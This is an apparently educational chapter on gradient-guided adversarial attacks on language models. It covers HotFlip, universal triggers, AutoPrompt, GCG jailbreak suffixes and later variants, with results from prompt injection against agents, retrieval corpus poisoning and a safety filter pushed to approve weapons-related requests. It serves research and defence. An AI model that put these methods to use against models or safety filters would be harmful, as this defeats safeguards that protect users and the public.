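Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on a film-review classifier that reads whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a review means, so the classifier could be right to change its label. They therefore required the replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they ruled out changes to common function words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these limits, HotFlip succeeded with one or two swaps on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, it replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that mocked a film by praising its title.

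The researchers suggest that character-level models are easier to fool because they compute a representation for any string of letters, even a misspelling, so a single typo can move a word's representation close to that of an unrelated word. In their news classifier, "loral", a corruption of "local", ended up near "moral" and "coral". The 2% rate for words is also low because the edits had to meet strict limits on changing the meaning. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't have to respect those limits and can add nonsense words to a request.

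Most current language models read tokens that are usually longer than one character. Changing one letter can make the tokenizer split a word into different tokens, so the edit is no longer a swap at one position. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that HotFlip's way of scoring characters is valid only for character-level models. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the embeddings of whole sentences. For every one-character variant of a sentence, it multiplies the change in embeddings by the gradient to estimate the change in loss, then trains the model on the variant with the highest estimate.

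Swapping whole tokens avoids the problem, and researchers still use HotFlip this way. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) used it against search systems that rank passages by how similar their embeddings are to the embedding of a user's query. The attack repeatedly picks a position in a passage, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and keeps the one that most increases the passage's measured similarity to a set of queries. Averaging the queries into a single target cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes.

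They added ten such passages to a collection of 2.7 million. With one search model, Contriever, at least one of the ten appeared in the top 20 results for 96.9% of test queries. The figure was 2.9% with another model, DPR, which was trained on questions from the same dataset. Li and colleagues propose using the passages as negative examples when training search models, so that the models learn to rank them lower.

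## How can one short phrase fool a model on many inputs?

HotFlip finds edits to one text and has to search again for the next. Wallace and colleagues applied its scoring rule to a whole dataset to search for triggers, which are short token sequences that cause a chosen output when someone adds them to many different inputs. They called these phrases universal adversarial triggers, with "universal" referring to inputs. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that triggers do not always work on other models.

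The attacker needs gradients only during the search. After that, they can publish the phrase for anyone to paste in front of a text. Triggers are also useful for studying models, because a phrase that works across a dataset points to a general pattern in the model's errors, whereas a successful HotFlip edit shows an error on one text.

### Searching over a whole dataset

The search looks for the trigger that gives the lowest average loss:

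minimise over t_adv: E_{t∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is a text from the dataset T, t_adv is the trigger, and the semicolon joins the two. The model is f, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and L is the loss measured against ỹ. E is the average over texts.

The search starts by putting a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch, for example a set of positive film reviews. A forward and a backward pass give a gradient at each trigger position for each review, and the search averages these gradients over the batch. It uses the average to compute a HotFlip score for every possible replacement at each position, and the most negative score marks the most promising swap. A given swap changes the embedding by the same amount in every review, so this gives the same result as scoring the swap on each review and averaging the scores.

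Averaging over a batch can change which word the search chooses. Suppose the estimated changes in loss for a batch of three reviews are −3, +1 and +1 with one word, and −1 for each review with another. An attack on the first review alone would choose the first word. The trigger search chooses the second because its average is −1, compared with about −0.33 for the first.

The search uses these estimates only to shortlist tokens. At each position, from left to right, it measures the exact loss on the batch for each shortlisted token and keeps the best partly updated triggers. This is a beam search like HotFlip's, but it ranks candidates by measured loss. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates per position greatly improved a sentiment trigger. Keeping several partial triggers made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably with question answering.

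### What the triggers did

The first target was a small classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from the search, since adding "awful" to the start of a review arguably does make it more negative. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting these three words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

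Banning sentiment words makes the task much harder. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the attack with those words allowed, and the gradient-guided search cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. Sampling random words and keeping those with the best loss worked nearly as well. It cut accuracy to 11.3%, and its trigger included "pointless" and "lifeless".

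Wallace and colleagues next attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Given a first sentence (the premise), the model has to decide whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). When the researchers put "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" arguably changes the meaning of the hypothesis, but "championship" was just as damaging and made the same model label 98.4% of entailment pairs as neutral.

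GPT-2 continues a text instead of labelling it, so the attack had no single correct or incorrect output to aim for. The researchers wrote thirty racist sentences and searched for a six-token trigger that made GPT-2 more likely to produce similar content, whatever the exact wording. They generated 100 continuations of the trigger and judged 63% explicitly racist. One of the six tokens names a racial group, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of 100 samples. The samples contained no user text, so the 63% does not measure how well the trigger works on varied inputs, for which the paper gives only a few examples.

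These triggers are easy to spot. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues calculated that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" had an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. They instead used gradients to steer a text generator towards fluent triggers. Their best eight-word phrase cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%, while a nonsense trigger of the same length cut it to 2.9%. People rated 44% of texts with fluent triggers as natural, compared with 23% of those with nonsense triggers and 83% of unaltered texts.

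Newer models have a similar weakness. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) found short, irrelevant passages that led reasoning models to wrong answers when added to maths problems.

### Biases in the SNLI dataset

The success of "nobody" comes from how people wrote the dataset. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Workers also often wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

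These habits leave clues to the label in the hypothesis itself. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67% of the pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. They also tested three stronger models that were given the premise too, which scored 92% to 93% on the pairs that the simple classifier got right, but only 69% to 73% on the others.

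To see whether triggers exploited the same clues, Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's words by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class)) ]

A word's value for a label is high when the word appears with that label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction, and most of the other trigger words ranked near the top for their labels. The researchers also tested high-ranking contradiction words as triggers. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Anyone with the training data could have found these triggers by counting words, without using a gradient.

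The triggers had much less effect on pairs that were already contradictions, lowering average accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot exploit this tendency, because the words it would need to contain are different for every premise.

The biases also appear in data that language models write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 64% to 72% on SNLI and 82% to 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

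### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about short passages, which a model answers by selecting words from the passage. Wallace and colleagues put a trigger at the start of each passage. The trigger contained a fixed false answer, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and the search chose the words around it. An attack counted as a success only if the model selected exactly the false answer.

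The researchers compared these triggers with two simpler attacks. One added only the false answer, and the other surrounded that answer with words that often appear next to real answers of that type, using the best of 20 random combinations.

| Question type | False answer alone | With common neighbouring words | Trigger from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
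| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Word counts were enough to break the SNLI models but added little here, so the gradient-guided search found something that simple statistics missed. The specific answer hardly mattered, since replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and keeping the rest of the trigger the same gave a success rate of 49.2%.

A further test, in which the researchers cut every question down to its question word, such as "where?", helped to explain this. The triggers succeeded every time on "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of the time on "why" questions. The models were relying heavily on finding something of the right type, such as a place for "where", and the trigger supplied a strong candidate. The other words in a full question gave the models some protection, but often not enough.

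### AutoPrompt

Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh, two of the researchers behind the triggers, then helped adapt the search for a different purpose. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure what BERT and RoBERTa had learned from their original training, which consisted of filling in blanks in text. One can test such a model on a fact by giving it a sentence like "Obama was born in" followed by a blank. But as Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, a model may have learned a fact and still fail on a badly worded prompt. The score from any one prompt is therefore a lower limit on what the model has learned, and a better prompt can raise the score.

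AutoPrompt searches for that better prompt as follows:

1. A template combines the input, a few trigger tokens and a blank for the model to fill. Every input for a given task or type of fact shares the same trigger tokens.
2. The program decides which words count as each answer. For facts, the answer is itself a word. For sentiment, a small classifier learns to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the blank, and the program uses it to pick words associated with each label. The probability of "positive" is then the sum of the probabilities of the positive words.
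3. The program runs a batch of labelled examples forward and backward. For each token w in the vocabulary, it multiplies w's embedding by the gradient of log p(y | prompt), where y is the correct label, and shortlists the tokens with the highest scores.
4. It measures the correct label's probability with each shortlisted token on a second batch, keeps the best token, and repeats.

The score in step 3 leaves out the current token's embedding, which HotFlip subtracts. That term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking does not change.

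AutoPrompt's prompts raised RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4%, and BERT's from 63.2% to 82.3%. On a standard test of factual knowledge, BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best single prompts that Jiang and colleagues had collected from text and paraphrases. Shin and colleagues concluded that earlier estimates had understated BERT's factual knowledge.

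Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that much of this gain came from patterns in the training examples. AutoPrompt learns its prompts from about a thousand example facts per type, and in those examples companies often share a name with their products, for instance. A word-counting classifier trained on the same examples correctly answered 24.6% of the test questions without using a language model. Zhong and colleagues then split the facts by whether their pattern-based models could predict them. AutoPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 68.2% on the predictable facts, but only from 24.3% to 26.7% on the others. One prompt, for the positions people had held, made BERT answer "bishop" every time.

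So AutoPrompt had found shortcuts in its data, much as the trigger search had in SNLI. In a sentence-pair task on a different dataset, the words it selected to represent contradiction included "nobody". Shortcuts are no problem for an attacker, but they can mislead a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned.

The prompts often look like nonsense. RoBERTa's best sentiment prompt was a string of unrelated words that included "atmosphere" and "dialogue". In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied why such prompts work, using 208 ten-token prompts that a later gradient-guided search had found for one open model. They could delete at least one token from 73.2% of the prompts without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords loosely related to the output.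 The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it usually led naturally into the model's continuation. They call using such prompts to extract knowledge "somewhat obsolete", since newer models respond well to ordinary language, but still consider their use in attacks a concern.

### The same search with opposite goals

Wallace et al. and Shin et al. both used film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Each team added one set of tokens to every review, used the gradient to shortlist replacements for those tokens, and chose among them by measuring the loss. The main difference was that Wallace et al. looked for tokens that made the wrong label more likely, while Shin et al. looked for tokens that made the right one more likely.

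The two teams attacked different models, but Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, ran the search for both purposes on the same one, GPT-2. Let F(r, d) be the total log-probability of a set of example texts that present group d in a negative, neutral or positive way, as r specifies. To make the model favour group 2 over group 1, the search maximises

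F(neg, 1) + F(pos, 2) − F(pos, 1) − F(neg, 2)

To reduce negative text about both groups, it maximises

F(neu, 1) + F(pos, 1) + F(neu, 2) + F(pos, 2) − F(neg, 1) − F(neg, 2)

Both versions worked. Sheng and colleagues also tried the second version on DialoGPT, a conversational model, using a classifier to score how favourably its replies presented people. Without a trigger, the average score was 0.30 for names common among Black Americans and 0.37 for names common among white Americans. With the trigger, the averages rose to 0.53 and 0.52. The gap also shrank for names that the search had not used, from 0.08 to 0.02.

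A company that lets outsiders compute gradients on its model would see the same sequence of operations whether they were attacking the model or trying to reduce bias. To tell the two apart, it would have to examine the target texts and how the search uses them.

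## How does GCG search for a jailbreak suffix?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for tokens to add to the end of a request so that a chatbot complies instead of refusing. These tokens form an adversarial suffix. Zou and colleagues built GCG in 2023 from existing techniques, and much of it resembles the trigger search and AutoPrompt. Its loss is lower when the chatbot's reply is more likely to open affirmatively. GCG uses the token gradient of this loss to shortlist swaps at every position in the suffix, then computes the exact loss for a random sample from the shortlist.

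### Aiming for an affirmative opening

A chatbot's software adds the developer's instructions to the user's message, along with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. GCG keeps these additions and the request itself fixed, and changes only the suffix.

The loss requires a target text, for which Zou and colleagues use an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. For "Tell me how to pick a lock", the target would be "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". They found that a model that starts this way usually goes on to give the answer. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because a request has many possible answers, and any particular one may be very unlikely. It would also fit only one request.

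"Sure" alone would be an easier target, but a suffix could produce it by changing the subject. For example, "Sure" would be a natural reply to an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. Changing the subject is much less likely to work when the target also repeats the request.

If x is the whole input and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the target, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

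An affirmative target also works for attacks on AI agents, models that use tools such as email. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A plain sentence announcing the action worked better as a target than the exact command that the agent sends to a tool.

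### One step of the search

Suppose the suffix has two tokens and the loss is 2.0, so the model gives the target opening a probability of about 14%. GCG runs the model forward and backward once to get a token gradient at both positions. At each position, it shortlists the token swaps with the most negative first-order estimates of the change in loss.

GCG then draws a random sample of swaps to test. For each one, it picks a position at random and a token at random from that position's shortlist. It makes a loss query for every swap in the sample and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In this invented example, each shortlist has two tokens and GCG tests three of the four swaps:

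| Position | New token | Estimated change in loss | Measured loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "maple" | −0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | "seven" | −0.3 | Not tested |
| 2 | "begin" | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | "below" | −0.4 | 1.9 |

GCG puts "begin" in position 2, which raises the probability of the target opening to about 25%. HotFlip would have used the estimates to choose "maple", which makes the loss worse. GCG then computes a new gradient for the changed suffix and repeats the process, usually hundreds of times. The published algorithm always makes the best swap in the sample, even if every swap tested is worse than the current suffix, so the loss sometimes rises between steps.

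Most of the computing time goes into the loss queries, since each step needs only one backward pass but many forward passes. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, timed the search on data-centre graphics cards. Attacks took just over a minute on Vicuna-7B, 18 minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 27 minutes on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2. (The "7B" in a model's name means that it has about 7 billion weights.)

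GCG works with token indices, but an attacker usually has to submit text. The model's software may split that text into different tokens from the ones GCG chose, and the suffix may then stop working. Hofer and colleagues therefore discarded any candidate that changed when they converted it to text and back to tokens.

### The one change from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt chooses one position at the start of each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

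Zou and colleagues call this change "seemingly minor" and were surprised by how much it helped. One likely reason is that, at any given step, changing the token at most positions would help little. If only two positions in a 20-token suffix have useful replacements, AutoPrompt, which picks one position at random per step, will pick a useful one in only one step out of ten and make no progress in the other nine. GCG, testing 100 swaps per step, will try about ten at those two positions each step.

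### One suffix for many requests

To find a suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up the token gradients and losses from all of them, much as the trigger search averages them over a batch of texts. Before adding the gradients, it limits the size of each one so that no single request dominates the total. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

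GCG can also optimize one suffix against several models at once. If the models share a vocabulary, GCG can add their token gradients, even if their embeddings differ in length. Zou and colleagues did this with two sizes of Vicuna to find suffixes that might also work on models whose gradients they could not compute.

### Results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark called AdvBench to test GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, which the attacker must make the model output word for word. It also contains 500 harmful requests, where an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. They ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and each of the first 100 requests. They also searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others not used in the search.

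The table gives attack success rates for GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA. GCG and AutoPrompt tested the same number of swaps per step.

| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | One suffix per request, Vicuna | One suffix per request, Llama-2 | Single suffix on new requests, Vicuna | Single suffix on new requests, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% | 98% | 84% |
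| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

GCG outperformed AutoPrompt most on the hardest tasks. On Vicuna, both methods got the model to comply with almost every request, but GCG got it to output more than three times as many exact target strings. On Llama-2, GCG's single suffix worked on 84% of new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's. But each method produced only one such suffix per model, so some of that gap could be luck.

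Oddly, GCG's single suffix did better on Llama-2 than suffixes tailored to each request, which succeeded only 56% of the time. The search for the single suffix used far more computation because it tested every swap on several requests. A suffix that must work on many requests may also be less likely to exploit a quirk of one target sentence, which can make the model produce the right opening but no real answer.

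### Why PEZ and GBDA scored zero

PEZ and GBDA follow the gradient through the continuous space of embeddings, as an image attack does with pixels, and then convert the result to tokens. The conversion is the hard part, since Zou and colleagues found it "relatively trivial" to construct attacks that feed embeddings straight into a model.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ and used it mainly to find text prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. PEZ keeps a continuous embedding for each position in the prompt. At every step, it finds the nearest real token, computes the gradient at that token's embedding, and uses that gradient to update the continuous embedding.

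The film-review example shows why PEZ needs the moving embedding. The attacker wants to raise the loss, and the gradient at "good" (2, 1) is (−0.5, 0.2). With a step size of 0.8, the first step leads to (1.6, 1.16), where the nearest token is still "good". A method that moved to the nearest token after each step would return to (2, 1) every time. PEZ continues from (1.6, 1.16) to (1.2, 1.32), where the nearest token is "fine".

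But PEZ then chooses "fine" only because it was the nearest token on the way. The estimated first-order gain is 0.5 for "fine" and 1.3 for "bad", but PEZ does not compare the two. Unlike GCG, it also never measures the loss for several possible replacements to pick the best one.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities. During the search, the model receives a mixture of token embeddings weighted by these probabilities. For example, 60% "good" and 40% "bad" gives 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) = (0.8, 0.6). The closest token to this point is "fine", even though the final text will contain either "good" or "bad". GBDA reduces this mismatch by drawing random mixtures that lie closer to single tokens,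 but some mismatch remains.

When the search ends, GBDA draws tokens from the probabilities it has learned. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these texts can fail even when the search has lowered its approximate loss, so they draw several and stop at the first success. This worked well against classifiers. On AG's News, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. But that task has only four labels, and any wrong one counts as a success. An attacker who wants to force an exact string has to get every token right. GBDA also draws the token for each position independently, so it can easily break up a combination that works only as a whole.

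The comparison was also uneven because all the methods ran for the same number of steps, but GCG did at least ten times as much computation per step as PEZ or GBDA, judging by the published set-up. *Claudini* (2026) describes a fairer test, which gave 33 published methods the same amount of computation and measured how well they could make five open models produce random sequences of tokens. GCG's average loss was 4.43, compared with 9.24 for AutoPrompt and about 11 for both PEZ and GBDA.

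In the same test, two newer continuous methods, PGD and ADC, did about as well as GCG, with average losses of 4.44 and 4.47. ADC starts with a mixture of many tokens at each position and gradually narrows it towards a single token. The poor results of PEZ and GBDA therefore seem to come from how they convert their solutions back to real tokens, rather than from continuous search in general.

### What counts as a successful attack?

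Whether a model has complied with a request is a matter of judgement, unlike whether an exact string appears in its output. Many researchers use a simple automatic check that counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This is called a prefix-based check because refusals usually begin with these phrases.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this check with a stricter one, in which GPT-4o classified each response as harmful or not. GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by the phrase check but 62.6% by GPT-4o's classification. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. A response can avoid every refusal phrase and still be harmless or useless, and GCG's loss makes this more likely because it rewards only the opening of the response. The phrase check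 can also miss a successful attack, for instance if a model apologises and then complies.

A language model used as a judge can also overstate success. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge attacks on an agent from the agent's first response. For the open model Qwen3-4B, the judge identified every attack that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it labelled successful had worked. The researchers therefore based their reported success rates on the agent's actions, such as whether it had sent the email.

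These differences make it hard to compare studies. For ordinary GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56% success, with people judging doubtful cases. Mu and colleagues reported 58% with a phrase check. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reported 40% with GPT-4 as the judge. The studies also used different request samples and search lengths, so the choice of judge may explain only part of the gap.

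### Larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues found that GCG succeeded less often against larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests against a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 39.9% against a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They suggest that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes, which makes good suffixes harder to find.

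This is weak evidence that size itself protects a model. Different companies trained the three models in different ways, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers also kept the searches short to save computation, which could have weakened the attack most on the hardest model. Success also depended on the kind of request, rising to 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B for requests to write harmful code.

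Mu and colleagues found no such decline when they compared two sizes of Llama-2. GCG succeeded on 58% of requests with the 7-billion-weight version and 74% with the 13-billion-weight version. They used only 50 requests and a phrase check, so the larger model may not be easier to attack, but the result doesn't suggest that it is harder.

*Claudini* reports much higher success on another recent OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. This model is a filter that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. The researchers tried to make it skip its reasoning and approve requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing variant of GCG succeeded on 47.5% of 40 requests set aside for testing. New variants written by an AI agent reached 75% and 80%. The target was a short, fixed verdict, which is probably easier to force than a detailed answer.

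The agent-written attacks also worked every time on a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection, although they only had to make it output one word. The researchers used ten times as much computation on this model as on the 8-billion-parameter version. A low success rate on a large model may therefore just mean that the search was too short.

On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues' prompt injections succeeded 23.0% of the time when GCG searched separately for each task and 24.1% when it searched for tokens that worked across tasks. They succeeded less often on Google's Gemma3-4B, but that model was also worse at ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

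### Does it have to be a suffix?

Zou and colleagues put the adversarial tokens at the end of the request, and most later researchers did the same. Eddoubi and colleagues tested this placement by running GCG twice on 100 AdvBench requests, once with the tokens before the request and once with them after it.

| Model | Success with tokens before the request | Success with tokens after the request |
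|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position was best for every model, and moving the tokens to the other position after the search sometimes helped. On Vicuna, tokens that GCG had found as a prefix worked on 83% of requests in that position, and on 99% when the researchers also tried them as a suffix and counted a success in either position. A second try can only add successes, so some increase is expected, but an attacker can easily make that second try.

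Tokens can also go inside the request. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat that ran a short search at every possible insertion point in each of 50 requests. The end of the request was never the best place. A 12-token request has 13 insertion points, so if all were equally good, the end would be best only about four times in 50. The result therefore only suggests that the end is worse than average, at least for short searches.

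Jeong and colleagues found that the search reached a lower loss at positions where the model attended more to the inserted tokens just before it began its answer. These positions mostly stayed the same as the tokens changed, so an attacker can identify them before the search begins. Spreading the tokens over several of these positions raised attack success rates by 14% on average across the models and GCG variants tested.

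Hofer and colleagues got their best results by placing tokens on both sides of the hidden instruction. In one set of office tasks, this succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when all the tokens came before the instruction and 3% when they all came after it. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) also reports much more success with prefixes than suffixes on LLaDA, a model that fills in its answer in stages instead of writing it from left to right. In 11% of those prefix attacks, the search found a working prompt but finished with one that failed, so lowering the loss further can make an attack worse.

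A developer that tests its model only with suffixes can therefore overestimate how well the model resists GCG.

### Later variants

Some variants change the loss. AttnGCG adds a term that favors suffixes that draw more of the model's attention, and REINFORCE-GCG replaces the fixed opening with a score for the model's actual answers. I-GCG uses a wider range of target openings and can change several positions in one step. In Mu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, I-GCG succeeded on every request, compared with 58% to 64% for ordinary GCG, although the phrase check may overstate both results.

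Other variants change how the search uses or obtains the gradient. MAC combines each gradient with those from earlier steps, so one misleading gradient has less influence. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses a small trained program to predict the gradient from the model's activations instead of running the backward pass. It still tests the shortlisted swaps exactly, so the predictions don't have to be perfect.

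Some variants also change the testing stage. Probe Sampling uses a smaller model to screen candidates before testing them on the target model. Tan and colleagues' T-GCG sometimes accepts a swap that is not the best in the sample, which can help the search escape a dead end. With its better setting, T-GCG raised the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B from 68.7% to 73.6% by the phrase check, but success as judged by GPT-4o did not clearly improve.

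To find tokens that the suffix doesn't need, Mu and colleagues' Mask-GCG learns a weight for each position, removes tokens with low weights, and restores them if the loss rises. It removed an average of 7.5% of the tokens from 30-token suffixes without clearly reducing success, and cut the average attack time by about 17%. In one case it shortened a suffix from 30 tokens to 18, but usually most of the tokens were necessary.

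GCG's suffixes mostly look like gibberish, although Zou and colleagues noticed that one included a recognisable instruction to begin with "Sure". *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a text-generating diffusion model to guide the search towards readable wording. *SALSA* (2026) describes a generator that is trained on suffixes from earlier searches and can produce new ones without a separate search for each request.

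Part of the advantage of many of these variants may come from better settings. In *Claudini*'s equal-compute test, only seven methods had a lower average loss than the original GCG, and the best of them reached 3.23. Tuning GCG's settings with an automatic tool lowered its loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost matching that variant. The test used random target tokens and left out jailbreak-specific features, so it may underestimate variants that depend on them.

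The researchers also had an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, write and test new methods after giving it the code and results for the existing ones. The agent's best methods reached an average loss of 1.85, mostly by combining ideas from published attacks and tuning their settings.

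## How much does the gradient contribute to the search?

GCG uses the token gradient to shortlist token swaps and loss queries to choose among them. An attacker who can see output probabilities but not gradients can still make the loss queries, so withholding gradients helps only to the extent that the gradient's shortlist is better than a random one. If Rando and colleagues are right that these searches are nearly random, that benefit is small.

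To measure the gradient's contribution, a researcher can run the search twice with the same starting suffix, loss, number of steps and number of swaps tested per step. One run draws its swaps from the gradient's shortlist and the other from random tokens. Both keep the swap with the lowest measured loss, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the gradient. The comparison should be repeated many times because both searches depend partly on chance.

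A gradient that predicts single swaps quite well may still make little difference in this test. In the earlier invented example, the gradient made each swap ten times as likely to help, which gave a large advantage to an attacker who tested 20 swaps, but GCG usually tests hundreds per step. With 500 tests, the chance of finding a helpful swap would be almost 100% with the gradient and 99% without it. The gradient could still lead to swaps that lower the loss more, so researchers have to compare whole searches.

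### Do better-ranked swaps help more?

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) checked how well the gradient ranks swaps in searches for text that strongly activates a feature inside a model. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that ideally corresponds to one pattern in the text, such as references to Marvel films. Interpretability researchers run these searches to learn what a feature responds to. GCG can run them if its usual loss is replaced with the negative of the feature's activation.

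The researchers replayed saved GCG runs for each of 50 features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. During the replays, they generated 128 new swaps, half from the 1,024 tokens ranked highest by gradient and half from tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. They recorded which swaps raised the activation and how highly they ranked by gradient.

Within the gradient's shortlist, swaps ranked near the top were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom. But the top-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, which means that the gradient occasionally ranked an unusually good swap near the top.

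The ranking looked better when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, with better-ranked tokens helping more often than worse-ranked ones. The two findings are compatible because the shortlist covered only the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A ranking can separate promising tokens from unpromising ones and still put the most promising ones in the wrong order. This matters less for GCG, which samples at random from its shortlist, than for HotFlip, which takes the top-ranked token.

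The shortlist also misses good swaps. Among the tokens to which the model assigned high probability, many of the helpful ones ranked near the top by gradient, but another cluster of helpful tokens ranked near the bottom. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, whose benefit the gradient systematically underestimated.

Cardoso and colleagues also compared GCG with BEAST, a search that uses no gradients. BEAST builds a text by repeatedly adding tokens that the model considers likely and keeping the versions with the lowest loss. GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST on 56.4% of 486 features. It led in the model's early layers and fell slightly behind in the late ones, possibly because early features are only a few steps of computation from the embeddings, which makes a straight-line estimate more accurate. But the two methods differ in much more than the gradient, so this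 comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The researchers' hybrid of beam search and gradient-guided swaps beat GCG on 70.4% of features and BEAST on 84.0%, which suggests that the two methods fail on different features.

A single GCG run proves little because results vary between runs. In one set of experiments, GCG was run three times from the same starting text, and the gap between the best and worst final activation was typically 20% of the feature's highest activation in a large collection of ordinary text.

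### The same search with and without the gradient

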